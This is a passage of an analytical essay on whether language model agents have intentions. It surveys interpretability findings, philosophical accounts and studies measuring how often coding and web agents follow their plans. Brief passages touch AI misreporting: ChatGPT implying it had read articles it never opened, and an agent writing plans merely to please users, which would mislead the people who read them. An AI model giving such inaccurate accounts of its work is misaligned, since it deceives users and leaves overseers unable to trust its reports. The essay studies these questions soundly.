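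That effect can be weak or late. Models process text through a stack of layers, and *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that a probe could read what a message's sender was trying to accomplish several layers before this information drove the output. Some models represented the sender's aim but still responded only to the literal message, although the researchers could make them act on the aim by intervening on their internal activity. The study concerned other people's intentions rather than the model's own, but anyone who finds a plan represented inside an agent still has to check separately whether the agent acts on it.

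### Planning a rhyme

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked for representations that function as a model's own intentions. In an interview titled *Iwan Williams* on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he lists five marks of human intentions. They direct behaviour rather than describe the world, can concern the distant future, can be abstract (like an intention to get a well-paid job), involve commitment, and interact with other plans.

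One of his candidates is the function vector, a pattern of internal activity that Eric Todd and colleagues found in language models. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will continue with "down". The researchers extracted the pattern for finding opposites. When they inserted it while the model was processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare". So the pattern directs behaviour, and it is fairly abstract because it applies to any word that has an opposite.

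His other candidate comes from work Anthropic published in 2025. Its researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether Claude had chosen the rhyme in advance or had improvised word by word and found one at the end, they looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent something and affect the output. A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude had written any of the second line. It made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and also influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the line became unlikely to end in "rabbit".

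This is good evidence that a model can represent how a sentence will end and use that representation to write toward the ending. The experiment is also close in form to the test of dependence, because the ending changed when the researchers changed the representation.

Williams thinks the resemblance to intentions is weakest on commitment. Features for other endings, such as "habit", were also active and influenced the line. The model gives each possible next word a probability and the program draws one, so another run might end differently. By contrast, someone who intends to spend her holiday in Denmark no longer considers Thailand for the same week. Williams allows that researchers may find a representation that settles such questions, but he suspects that the architecture favours nudging the output over committing to it. In his abstract on PhilPeople, he calls his overall result mixed.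 He and five colleagues are more favourable in a paper on AI-generated art, where they argue that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have required of artists may arise in at least some generative models.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects to identifying an internal state as a belief, desire or intention by checking it against a list of functions. It argues that the match between state and list is too fragile in central cases, and that claims to have found such states need behavioural evidence.

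Even if the "rabbit" feature is a small plan, it falls well short of an intention to act tomorrow. The feature has to last for only six words, while an agent that intends to run the tests tomorrow has to keep that plan through other work, and often through a new session that starts with none of the model's earlier internal activity. The feature does shape the words leading up to the rhyme, which is a little like choosing means, but there are no rival projects to rule out when writing a couplet. People often know how a sentence will end before they start it, without having decided anything about the next day.

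Writing a plan down may supply some of the commitment that the features lack. Several endings are candidates before the model writes the last word, but only one is in the context afterwards. Andreas similarly argues that a model starts a text with no commitment to any particular set of beliefs, but that each sampled token narrows down what the supposed author could believe, and a good model keeps to those limits. Likewise, a coding agent might have been almost equally likely to propose either of two repairs, but once it has written "I will patch the parser", the plan it reads at the next step contains only that repair.

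### Plans stored as text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, base their account on written plans. In the agents they describe, files of ordinary sentences play the roles of beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The program gives the sentences these roles by specifying how the language model should process them. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues (2023), where each character has a backstory and a growing record of experiences. The program feeds a character's important memories to a language model, which writes a plan for the next day. The plan determines what the character does, though it can change in response to events.

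Their argument assumes that a state counts as a plan if it does what plans do, and claims that the stored sentences do this. The assumption suits anyone who follows Bratman in describing intentions by their effects. The claim about the sentences is only partly true of coding agents, whose plans are usually advisory. One also has to know how a program uses a file before reading it as a plan, because the program could treat every stored sentence as an instruction to do the opposite.

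Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their arguments require only that these agents behave as though they had mental states, although they are sympathetic to the view that the agents really have them. They think language agents are safer than other AI systems partly because people can read their goals and plans. That benefit depends on the agent acting on the goals and plans it has recorded. If something else drives its behavior, people who read them will be falsely reassured.

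Goldstein and Levinstein are more doubtful in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They hold that beliefs, desires and intentions require both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act, and they think models clearly have the representations. One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

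Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have the relevant dispositions. On one theory they consider, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if those best explain its behaviour. Coding agents fit this fairly well, since they break a job into parts, fix what fails, and "often make an explicit bullet-point plan and then follow it". But Goldstein and Levinstein also list features of these agents that count against saying they have beliefs and desires. Users set their goals, each session starts afresh, and training gives them shallow tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt.

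The origin of the agent's goals seems the least serious of these objections, since an employee whose manager tells her to fix a bug can still intend to fix it. Starting afresh rules out some long projects, but many intentions need to last only as long as one job. Sensitivity to the prompt is more damaging, because if a trivial change of wording would have made the agent do something else, it had hardly settled on what to do. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing a psychology to models.

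They suggest two replies. Each session might be a separate agent with its own goals, so an agent playing chess on Tuesday has no interest in Monday's poetry. This explains why behaviour differs between sessions, but not why an agent drops its plan halfway through one. Alternatively, the varied behaviour might serve a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user. The agent would then have intentions, but its stated plans would be a bad guide to them, because it would write whatever plan the user was likely to approve.

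### A causal definition

These arguments would be easier to settle if there were an agreed way to measure what an agent is aiming at. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that no established method exists, and tries combining behaviour with internal evidence in an agent that navigates a grid. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a definition that needs only behaviour. By this definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

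Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let $U$ be its utility. In its simplest form, the definition says that the agent intends outcome $O$ if there is some other policy $\pi'$ it could have followed such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{O_\pi}]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if $O$ were fixed at the value it has under $\pi$. The full definition allows for several outcomes at once and for the circumstances in which each occurs. It also requires the set of outcomes and circumstances to be as small as possible, which excludes side effects.

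Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him and the fire costs him 2, so burning the garage is worth 8 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were guaranteed the payment either way, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and he wouldn't burn it, so he intended to get the payment. If the car were certain to be destroyed either way, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and he would still burn it, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

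Ward and colleagues apply this to a language model by describing a situation to it, then guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether its response changes. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call an ambulance and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. In another conversation, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

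A third case shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it read the explosive's name, or that the name may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. The ambulance case has the same problem, since any added sentence might change the response for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches an agent's real reasons if the agent responds optimally to every such change and switches policy only when it benefits, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

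Of the five tests, dependence is the closest to the definition, because both change one thing and look for a difference. But the definition changes the outcome instead of the plan. Guaranteeing that the bug is fixed could show why an agent patches the code, but not whether its plan led it to do so. The definition also covers part of filtering, since it counts means as intended along with ends. If Bob has to buy petrol to start the fire, he intends to buy it. However, the definition does not require him to rule out rival projects.

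Ward and colleagues' definition omits control, stability and correction. Control concerns an earlier plan, whereas they start from the action itself and distinguish their notion from an intention for the future. In their model, the agent makes only one decision. It can choose a policy covering many moves, but it can't reconsider that choice. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the definition to build tests of whether models have consistent intentions, such as an intention to be helpful, which is a more general trait than sticking to a particular plan. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) comes nearer to stability with a numerical measure of intention over time. It counts an agent as committed to a goal if the measure stays high from some point on, and falls substantially only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or can't reach it.

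### The model, the program and the character

If a language model agent has an intention, the model is a poor candidate for what holds it, though it is the most obvious one. The same model can serve thousands of people at once, and the plan in one session may be to delete a file while the plan in another is to keep a similar file. If both plans belonged to the model, it would constantly be pursuing conflicting policies, yet neither user would be worse off. Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly treat representation as mainly a question about models, and dispositions to act as mainly a question about the chatbots built on them.

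On Andreas's account, the intention might belong to a character, the author whose text the model is in effect continuing. This would explain how one model can have so many incompatible plans. But unlike the plan of a character in a story, the coding agent's plan can have consequences outside the text, because the program runs the model's commands.

Any intention therefore most plausibly belongs to the model together with its program and stored text, for as long as the job lasts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see the agent in roughly this way, comparing the language model to its cerebral cortex. On this view, however, steadiness that comes from the program, as in the fixed-plan set-up of Oota and colleagues, would count as the agent's own, so it still matters whether the model was following the text or a hook was blocking every alternative.

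### Predicting an action and deciding on it

A man can predict that he will eat a third biscuit without having decided to. If he then leaves it, his prediction was wrong. If he had decided to eat it, leaving it would mean that he changed his mind or failed to act on his decision. In Williams's example of the same difference, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief if the fridge is empty, whereas someone who intends there to be beer in it should go and buy some.

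Predicting and deciding are hard to tell apart in a language model, because the same calculation does both. While the model reads a user's message, its probabilities are at most a forecast of what comes next. When it is the model's turn to write, the program picks a token using those probabilities, so the forecast determines what the model writes. For the next token, then, there is hardly any difference between predicting and deciding. The difference matters again for a plan, which concerns things the agent will do much later. When a coding agent writes "I will run the tests", that could be a good guess about what an agent in its position does next, rather than a decision to run them.

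Williams thinks a model's training history may affect whether it has intentions. On one theory, a thing's function depends on what it was selected for, as hearts were selected for pumping blood. A model that has only learned to predict other people's text was never selected for producing anything, so its representations may direct its output only as a side effect. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own output, which makes it more plausible that the function of those representations is to direct it. On this view, reinforcement learning would be a reason to attribute intentions to a model, though Stone and Stojnić consider it a reason not to.

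An experiment could help distinguish a prediction from a decision. Suppose an agent writes that it will run the tests, then reads reliable evidence that agents like it usually forget to. If the statement was a prediction, the agent should become less confident in it. If it was a decision, the agent should try to avoid forgetting, such as by adding a reminder or running the tests early.

### The context window as a notebook

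The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember, including the address of a museum. He always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts what he has written in it, so they conclude that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. Perhaps a language model agent can likewise have a plan that is stored in its context window.

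The context window has some advantages over the notebook. Otto has to remember to look at his notes, whereas the program gives the model the text at every step. Sending the same text again also leads the model to rebuild essentially the same internal activity, including anything like the "rabbit" feature, because in a typical language model the activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The feature may not come back if the program has replaced the conversation with a summary or removed the reasoning that came before the plan.

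The comparison with Otto is weaker on trust. Otto treats his own entries differently from a note that a stranger has slipped between the pages, but an agent may not treat its plan differently from the other text in its context. There is some evidence that models can draw on more than the wording to tell the two apart. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of whether models are aware of their internal states, researchers inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity. The models sometimes noticed and named the concepts, and they showed some ability to recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text they had read. An agent that could do this reliably would be better able to recognise a plan as its own.

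In Bratman's terms, the text in the context window is only a plan's structure. If the agent regularly treats what it has written as settled, the text and that tendency together could amount to a plan state. Similarly, Otto's notebook would not hold his beliefs if he never acted on what he wrote in it.

### Norms and regularities

An agent that keeps its plans consistent might be no different from a calendar program that refuses double bookings. The program follows a rule its developers chose, and we wouldn't call it rational for doing so, or irrational if it allowed double bookings. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) allows that models may be capable of some brief coordination within a session, but expresses doubt that they have sustained intentions with smaller ones nested inside them. It adds that the rational requirements on human communicative intentions don't straightforwardly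 apply to models.

A norm might not apply to an agent that can't comply with it. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument of this form about belief, based on work by the philosopher Grace Helton. If having a belief involves an obligation to revise it given strong evidence against it, and nobody is obliged to do what they can't do, then a model that stopped learning after training has no beliefs. They reply that models do respond to new information within a conversation. The same reply works for plans, since an agent can read an error message and write a new plan. But the reply fails once the program has deleted the plan. An agent that then departs from the plan is like a person with amnesia, whom we wouldn't call fickle for departing from a plan they had forgotten.

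An agent may be able to comply with a norm without being subject to it. Under the test of correction, treating its own lapses as mistakes would be better evidence that the norm applies to it. An apology isn't enough to show this. When Guinzburg challenged ChatGPT about her essays, it told her she was right to be frustrated and promised an honest answer, then implied that it had read articles it had never opened. Going back to do the missing work would be stronger evidence, although training could instil that habit too.

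Whether such a habit amounts to following a norm depends partly on why the norms bind people. If Bratman is right that they rest on self-governance, they apply only to an agent with a standpoint of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein describe competing tendencies from training, system prompts and users, which make it doubtful that current agents have such a standpoint. Bratman's earlier, practical argument requires less of the agent, since a user has good reason to reject an inconsistent plan whether or not the agent was irrational in writing it.

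## How closely agents follow the plans they are given and the plans they write

Control is the easiest of the five tests to run on a large scale, because it only requires comparing a record of the agent's actions with the plan and counting the steps that match. Liu and colleagues did this for plans supplied in the agent's instructions, and Oota and colleagues for plans the agent had written itself. Both groups found that agents often depart from the plan. Liu and colleagues also found agents taking most of the plan's steps without having been given the plan, so a high match rate is harder to interpret than a low one.

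### Scoring a run against a plan

Liu and colleagues used SWE-agent, a program that runs a language model as a coding agent, to fix reported bugs in open-source projects. They collected 21,120 runs from four models. They compared the standard four-phase plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate) with seven alternatives. One was no plan. Two left out a phase (reproduction or validation), and two added a task (running the project's existing tests, or summarising the changes at the end). Another put the patch before reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

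A program labelled each action with a phase. For example, reading files counted as navigation. Writing a new test counted as reproduction before the first code change and as validation afterwards. Two authors labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and all three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly.

The score combines three measures. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ the number of phases, and $S$ the set of phases that occur in the run. *Plan phase compliance* is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out at all:

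$$PPC = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}$$

*Plan order compliance* depends on when each phase first occurs. Let $i_k$ be the step at which the agent first does the $k$th phase of the plan. Write these step numbers in the plan's order, then cross out as few as possible so that the rest increase from left to right. The measure is the number left over (LIS, for "longest increasing subsequence") divided by $m$:

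$$POC = \frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1, \ldots, i_m)}{m}$$

*Plan phase fidelity* falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention:

$$PPF = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, which limits how far a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

In one of the paper's example runs, the agent wrote and revised a reproduction test in steps 1 to 4, before looking at the code. It navigated in steps 5 to 7, patched at step 8 and first validated at step 10. All four planned phases occur and no others do, so $PPC = PPF = 1$. The plan's order is navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, and these phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. Removing the 5 leaves three increasing numbers, so $POC = 3/4$ and the score is $0.75^{1/3} \approx 0.91$.

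In another run, the agent navigated for three steps, patched the code at the fourth and submitted its work. It skipped two of the four phases, so $PPC = 1/2$. Only two phases occur in the right order, so $POC = 2/4$, while $PPF$ is still 1. The score is $0.25^{1/3} \approx 0.63$. Skipping a phase lowers the score more than doing it at the wrong time, because it reduces two of the measures.

Neither run fixed the bug. The run that scored 0.91 failed partly because the agent wrote a test for code it hadn't read. The score doesn't depend on how well the agent carried out a phase, so a reproduction test that fails to reproduce the bug counts as much as one that succeeds.

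### When habit and the plan disagree

When given the standard plan in their instructions, the four models differed considerably in how closely they followed it. Devstral-small, a small coding model from Mistral, went through the phases in order in nearly every run but also did things the plan didn't mention, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easier bugs and kept closer to the plan on harder ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but left out parts of it or did parts in the wrong order, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least of the four.

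Liu and colleagues then removed the plan and asked only for a fix. Devstral-small still mostly followed the same steps of navigating, reproducing, patching and validating. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction, while the two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched.

Devstral-small's behaviour shows why a compliance score can't establish dependence. A score compares a run with a plan, whereas dependence is a difference between runs:

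$$\Pr(\text{step} \mid \text{plan}) - \Pr(\text{step} \mid \text{no plan})$$

If an agent reproduces the bug in 95 per cent of runs with the plan and 95 per cent without it, its compliance on that step is high, but the plan has made no difference to how often it does the step. The log of a run with the plan will look the same whether the agent is following the plan or acting from a habit that the plan happens to describe.

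Other work suggests that such habits are common. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents differ in whether they read before they edit and in how much they validate. It also reports that each agent's pattern stays much the same on simple and complex tasks. GPT-5 mini seems to be a partial exception, since it skipped reproduction mainly on easier bugs.

A plan can evidently change what an agent does even if the agent follows it badly, so low compliance can also make a plan look less important than it is. The DeepSeek models followed the standard plan less closely than the other two models, but their success fell further when Liu and colleagues removed it. Without the plan, they tended to settle on a patch too early.

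Changing the plan gives better evidence, because the plan then differs from the agent's habit. When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Its order score in successful runs was 0.75, exactly the score an agent gets if it completes all four phases but ignores the swap every time. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to the patch, as the new plan required, but it had also done so without a plan. Its compliance is therefore no better evidence that it depends on the plan than Devstral-small's compliance with the standard plan.

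The swapped plan also comes close to a test of filtering. An agent that has adopted a plan to patch first should rule out testing first, and Devstral-small did not. Phase fidelity is not a good measure of filtering, because it falls when an agent does things outside the plan, even if they are compatible with it. An agent can run the existing tests and still do everything it planned, so filtering would not rule those tests out.

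When the plan omitted reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced the bug in many runs, but less consistently than when they had no plan. The omission seems to have made this step less likely, and they fixed noticeably fewer bugs. Omitting validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it normally relies on that phase to catch its own faulty patches. Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan. Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 exaggerate this harm, though. In 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format, and many of these runs ended after repeated errors that had little to do with planning.

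Adding a step could also hurt performance. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan began with running the existing tests, probably because the long output led it to try to fix the test set-up. Adding a summary step at the end made little difference to any model except DeepSeek-R1, which again had trouble with its tool calls.

Following the plan sometimes caused failures. Without the plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with it. Much of this was luck, and only 4 to 16 bugs per model remained after repeated runs. In these cases, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept patching the code to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues find this both interesting and worrying, since the model may have seen the answer in training.

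For the same reason, they repeated the study on newer bugs that models are less likely to have seen. Compliance fell by 13 per cent on average. The comparison covers only 31 bugs, which were also harder, but the drop is what one would expect if some of the compliance on the original bugs came from training on similar material.

### Reminders

An agent can also stray from a plan because the plan influences it less as the context grows. Liu and colleagues tested this by reinserting the standard plan every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs, and DeepSeek-V3 complied with the plan more, which suggests that some of its lapses were closer to losing track of the plan than to choosing to depart from it.

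But compliance hardly changed for the other three models, so closer plan-following can't be the whole reason they improved. The reminder may have helped them focus on the task in general. One could test this by inserting a different reminder, such as a restatement of the bug report, at the same intervals and seeing whether it worked as well.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested reminders of plans that the agent wrote itself. Their program asks the agent for a plan before it acts, lets it update the plan with a tool, and adds the current version to the model's input on every turn. They compared this with the same program without planning, on 500 software bugs and 89 command-line tasks.

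Nemotron-3 30B, the weakest of the four models, gained the most from planning. It fixed 25.2 per cent of the bugs with planning and 13.6 per cent without. Without planning, 69 per cent of its runs on the bugs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 28 per cent with planning. The two strongest models fixed slightly fewer bugs with planning, but at about 30 per cent lower cost, mainly because they did less checking after the patch. Planning made the weak model more likely to continue until it had tried a repair, and it made the strong ones finish sooner.

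This is some evidence of control, since an intention is supposed to make an agent, among other things, start the planned work and stop when it is done. It doesn't show that the particular steps mattered, because Fan and colleagues switched off the plan, the instructions to plan and the updating tool together. A plan with different steps might have had the same effect. The program also did part of what an intention is supposed to do by showing the model the plan every turn.

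### Plans that agents write themselves

Oota and colleagues asked whether agents carry out the plans they write. They used four sets of tasks: household chores in a text-based simulated home (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). For each task, the model first chose one of four kinds of plan. A *predefined* plan is a fixed list of steps, and a *sequential* plan lets the agent revise the remaining steps as it goes. A *hierarchical* plan divides the job into subgoals and divides those further. A *search* plan lists several alternative ways to do the task. The model then wrote the plan and received it back as text while it worked.

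A rule-based checker tested whether the agent had kept to its plan. The agent had to carry out every checkable step in the declared order, but it could take extra actions in between. This is much stricter than Liu and colleagues' score, which gives partial credit, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

| Tasks | Model | Runs that kept the plan | Success with no plan | Success with own plan |
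|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4% | 44.0% | 48.0% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7% | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 21.5% | 11.2% | 15.3% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 28.2% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5% | 17.9% | 22.3% |
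| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 12.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9% | 45.5% | 47.2% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2% | 33.2% | 33.8% |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 61.4% | 31.8% | 30.4% |

These figures come from the tables of Oota and colleagues. In their text, they summarise the first three sets of tasks as 22 to 45 per cent, which leaves out Gemma-4's 12 per cent on SWE-bench, and they give a narrower and mostly higher range for WebArena than their table supports. In most pairings, the agent kept to its plan in fewer than half its runs. The models were not the strongest of 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

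Agents kept longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept 39 per cent of its plans with four or five steps and 10 per cent of those with eight to ten. Some of this decline follows simply from having more steps. If an agent carries out each step with probability $q$, independently of the others, it keeps a plan of $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 kept 69 per cent of its plans with four or five steps, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.92. At that rate it would keep about 47 per cent of plans with nine steps, and it kept 45 per cent of those with eight to ten. The WebArena results therefore show no sign that it was less reliable at each step of a longer plan.

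On ALFWorld, by contrast, Gemma-4 kept 50 per cent of its plans with four or five steps but 5 per cent of those with six or seven. A constant rate per step would have given about 36 per cent for the longer plans. The kind of plan may explain part of this drop, since Gemma-4's hierarchical plans averaged ten steps and it kept fewer than 1 per cent of them. The longer plans may also have been for harder tasks.

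It is often unclear whether an agent has kept to its plan. In one ALFWorld run, the agent planned to fetch a pillow, put it on the sofa, and then do the same with a second pillow. At the armchair, it took the first pillow and tried to take the second as well. It then carried them to the sofa one at a time. The attempt to take both could count as a departure from the plan or as a harmless extra action.

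Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 ALFWorld runs independently. They agreed on 71. The usual statistic for this, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two people's kappa was 0.35, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55 runs. The checker's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other. The checker is about as good as a person at this job, but all three values are low, so the shares in the table could be quite inaccurate. Liu and colleagues had near-perfect agreement because they asked only what kind of action a single step was, which is an easier question.

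The checker also doesn't distinguish an agent that ignored its plan from one that tried to follow it and failed. In another ALFWorld run, the agent planned to find a tomato, heat it in the microwave and put it in the bin. It found the tomato and took it to the microwave, but then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave and never reached the bin. It was plainly trying to complete the plan, and control requires only that the agent try. The share of runs that kept the plan therefore probably understates how often the plan had some control over the agent.

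Having a plan made little difference to success. Of the twelve pairings in the table, six did better with a plan and six did worse, and the largest difference was 4.4 percentage points. These results don't show whether the plans changed the agents' behavior, since an agent could take a different route because of its plan and still succeed equally often. A more direct test is to change the text of a plan and see whether the agent's next action changes.

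### When a program enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also ran each kind of plan with a matching program. The fixed-plan set-up is their program for predefined plans. They did not use the checker on these runs because the program determines the order of the work.

The program controls which step the model receives, but not what the model does with it. The instructions for the predefined plan on ALFWorld tell the model that the step is "a HINT, not a rigid script" and that it should ignore the step if the task needs something else. On ALFWorld, the models completed every step of a predefined plan in 54 to 73 per cent of tasks, as judged by another language model. On SWE-bench, the two models tested did so in only 1 per cent.

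In the main result, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 0.48 to 0.92. The intermediate set-ups show where the increase came from.

| Set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% |
| No plan, three attempts, a judge picks one | 52.6% |
| The model's own plan, as text only | 48.0% |
| Program runs a predefined plan | 55.6% |
| Program runs a sequential plan | 63.3% |
| Program runs the kind of plan the model chose | 72.1% |
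| Program runs a hierarchical plan | 84.0% |
| Program runs a search plan | 91.8% |

The 92 per cent comes from running a search plan on every task, regardless of which kind of plan the model had chosen. The search program has the model write several candidate plans, 3.3 on average, and tries each one in a freshly reset home. A judge that can't see the official result then picks the best attempt. An agent in a real kitchen couldn't reset it between attempts. The model also treats each candidate plan as a hint, so the set-up with the highest figure in the table hardly holds the agent to any particular plan.

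Extra attempts don't explain the whole rise. Three attempts without a plan reached only 52.6 per cent with the same kind of judge, and at least one of the three succeeded in 60 per cent of tasks. Trying different plans seems to work better than repeating the task without a plan, which supports exploring alternatives rather than enforcing a single plan.

The predefined plan comes closest to pure enforcement, since the agent makes one attempt and never revises the list. DeepSeek-V4 scored about 8 percentage points higher with it than with its own plan as text. On the same tasks, Qwen3.6 gained 1 point and Gemma-4 gained 36, rising from 15.3 to 51.5 per cent. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 lost 10 points. Even these comparisons are rough, because the models often wrote a different kind of plan when they had it only as text. They suggest that enforcement helps a weak model most, as planning did for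 Nemotron-3 30B, and that a fixed list can lower scores when a website doesn't look as the agent expected.

DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 72.1 per cent of tasks when the program ran the kind of plan the model chose. This is the fairest single figure for what happens when someone acts on the model's declaration. However, when Oota and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the overall proportions the same, the real choices did not do reliably better than the shuffled ones. The models seem to have favoured certain kinds of plan regardless of the task.

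### Ulysses at the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song he begs, the crew tie him tighter, and the ship sails past. Jon Elster made the story the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On Elster's account, people bind themselves when they act now to make themselves more likely to carry out a certain decision later, and when the act works through a process in the outside world, such as the crew keeping Ulysses tied to the mast.

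When a program gives a model its steps in order, we can't tell from the log whether the model would have followed that order on its own. Ulysses is a similar case. He has himself tied to the mast because he expects his intention to fail. During the Sirens' song he no longer wants to sail past, so he does badly on the test of stability, but the ship keeps its course. Someone who had only a record of that course would learn nothing about his state of mind during the song.

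The rope is nevertheless Ulysses's own commitment, because he foresaw the temptation and asked the crew to tie him up. The agents in Oota and colleagues' study did nothing like this. The researchers built the programs, and the model could not choose to go without one. When it chose a kind of plan, its instructions described this as deciding how a "downstream agent" should organise its work, which is closer to giving someone else orders than to binding itself.

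The predefined plan is a little closer to the story. The planning model's instructions say that the plan is final and that nobody will revise it, so the model can at least take this into account when planning. But the model did not ask for this constraint. Elster himself later warned against treating constitutions as a society binding itself, since they often involve some people binding others.

Even if the program counts as part of the agent, the agent hasn't bound itself. To do that, it would have to take on the constraint because it expects to stray. People also have steady dispositions they never chose, and those aren't precommitments either. A coding agent would come much closer if it wrote its own hook to block edits it expected to make.

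An enforced plan of the kind that Oota and colleagues tested is therefore best described as a constraint whose content the agent supplies. A user who only wants her database settings left alone has no reason to care whether the agent keeps to the plan by itself or a program forces it to, unless she intends to run the same agent without the program. Good behaviour under enforcement is no evidence of what the agent will do on its own.

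### Telling revision from drift

A compliance score does not distinguish revision from drift. An agent that openly adopts a better plan scores as badly against the old plan as an agent that drifted from it. Telling them apart requires a record of when the plan changed.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, built an agent that keeps such a record. It plays Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. At every step the model either writes just an action, or writes a new plan between two markers and then an action. If $d_t$ is 1 when the agent writes a new plan at step $t$ and 0 when it doesn't, the plan in force is

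$$p_t = d_t \cdot p_{\text{new}} + (1 - d_t) \cdot p_{t-1}$$

Every revision is visible as a step where $d_t = 1$, and any other departure from the plan in force is drift.

Paglieri and colleagues trained a small model first on examples of planning and then by reinforcement learning, and had another language model judge its plans. After the first stage, the agent completed 16 per cent of its plans and replaced another 35 per cent for good reason. After both stages, the figures were 20 and 41 per cent. If these outcomes don't overlap, about two in five plans still ended in some other way. These would include cases of drift, plans the agent dropped for bad reasons, and plans cut short by the end of the game.

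Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) counted revisions in a different setting in *ControlScope*. Their agent writes a small program to do a job, such as making a contact list from student records. At a chosen point while the program runs, a reviewer (a language model) decides whether to let it continue, change the details of its next tool call or, in some conditions, replace the rest of the program. In one experiment, the program continued unchanged after 391 of 432 decisions. Twenty-five of those 391 were errors that the system treated as decisions to continue. Excluding these errors, the reviewer chose to continue about 90 per cent of the time.

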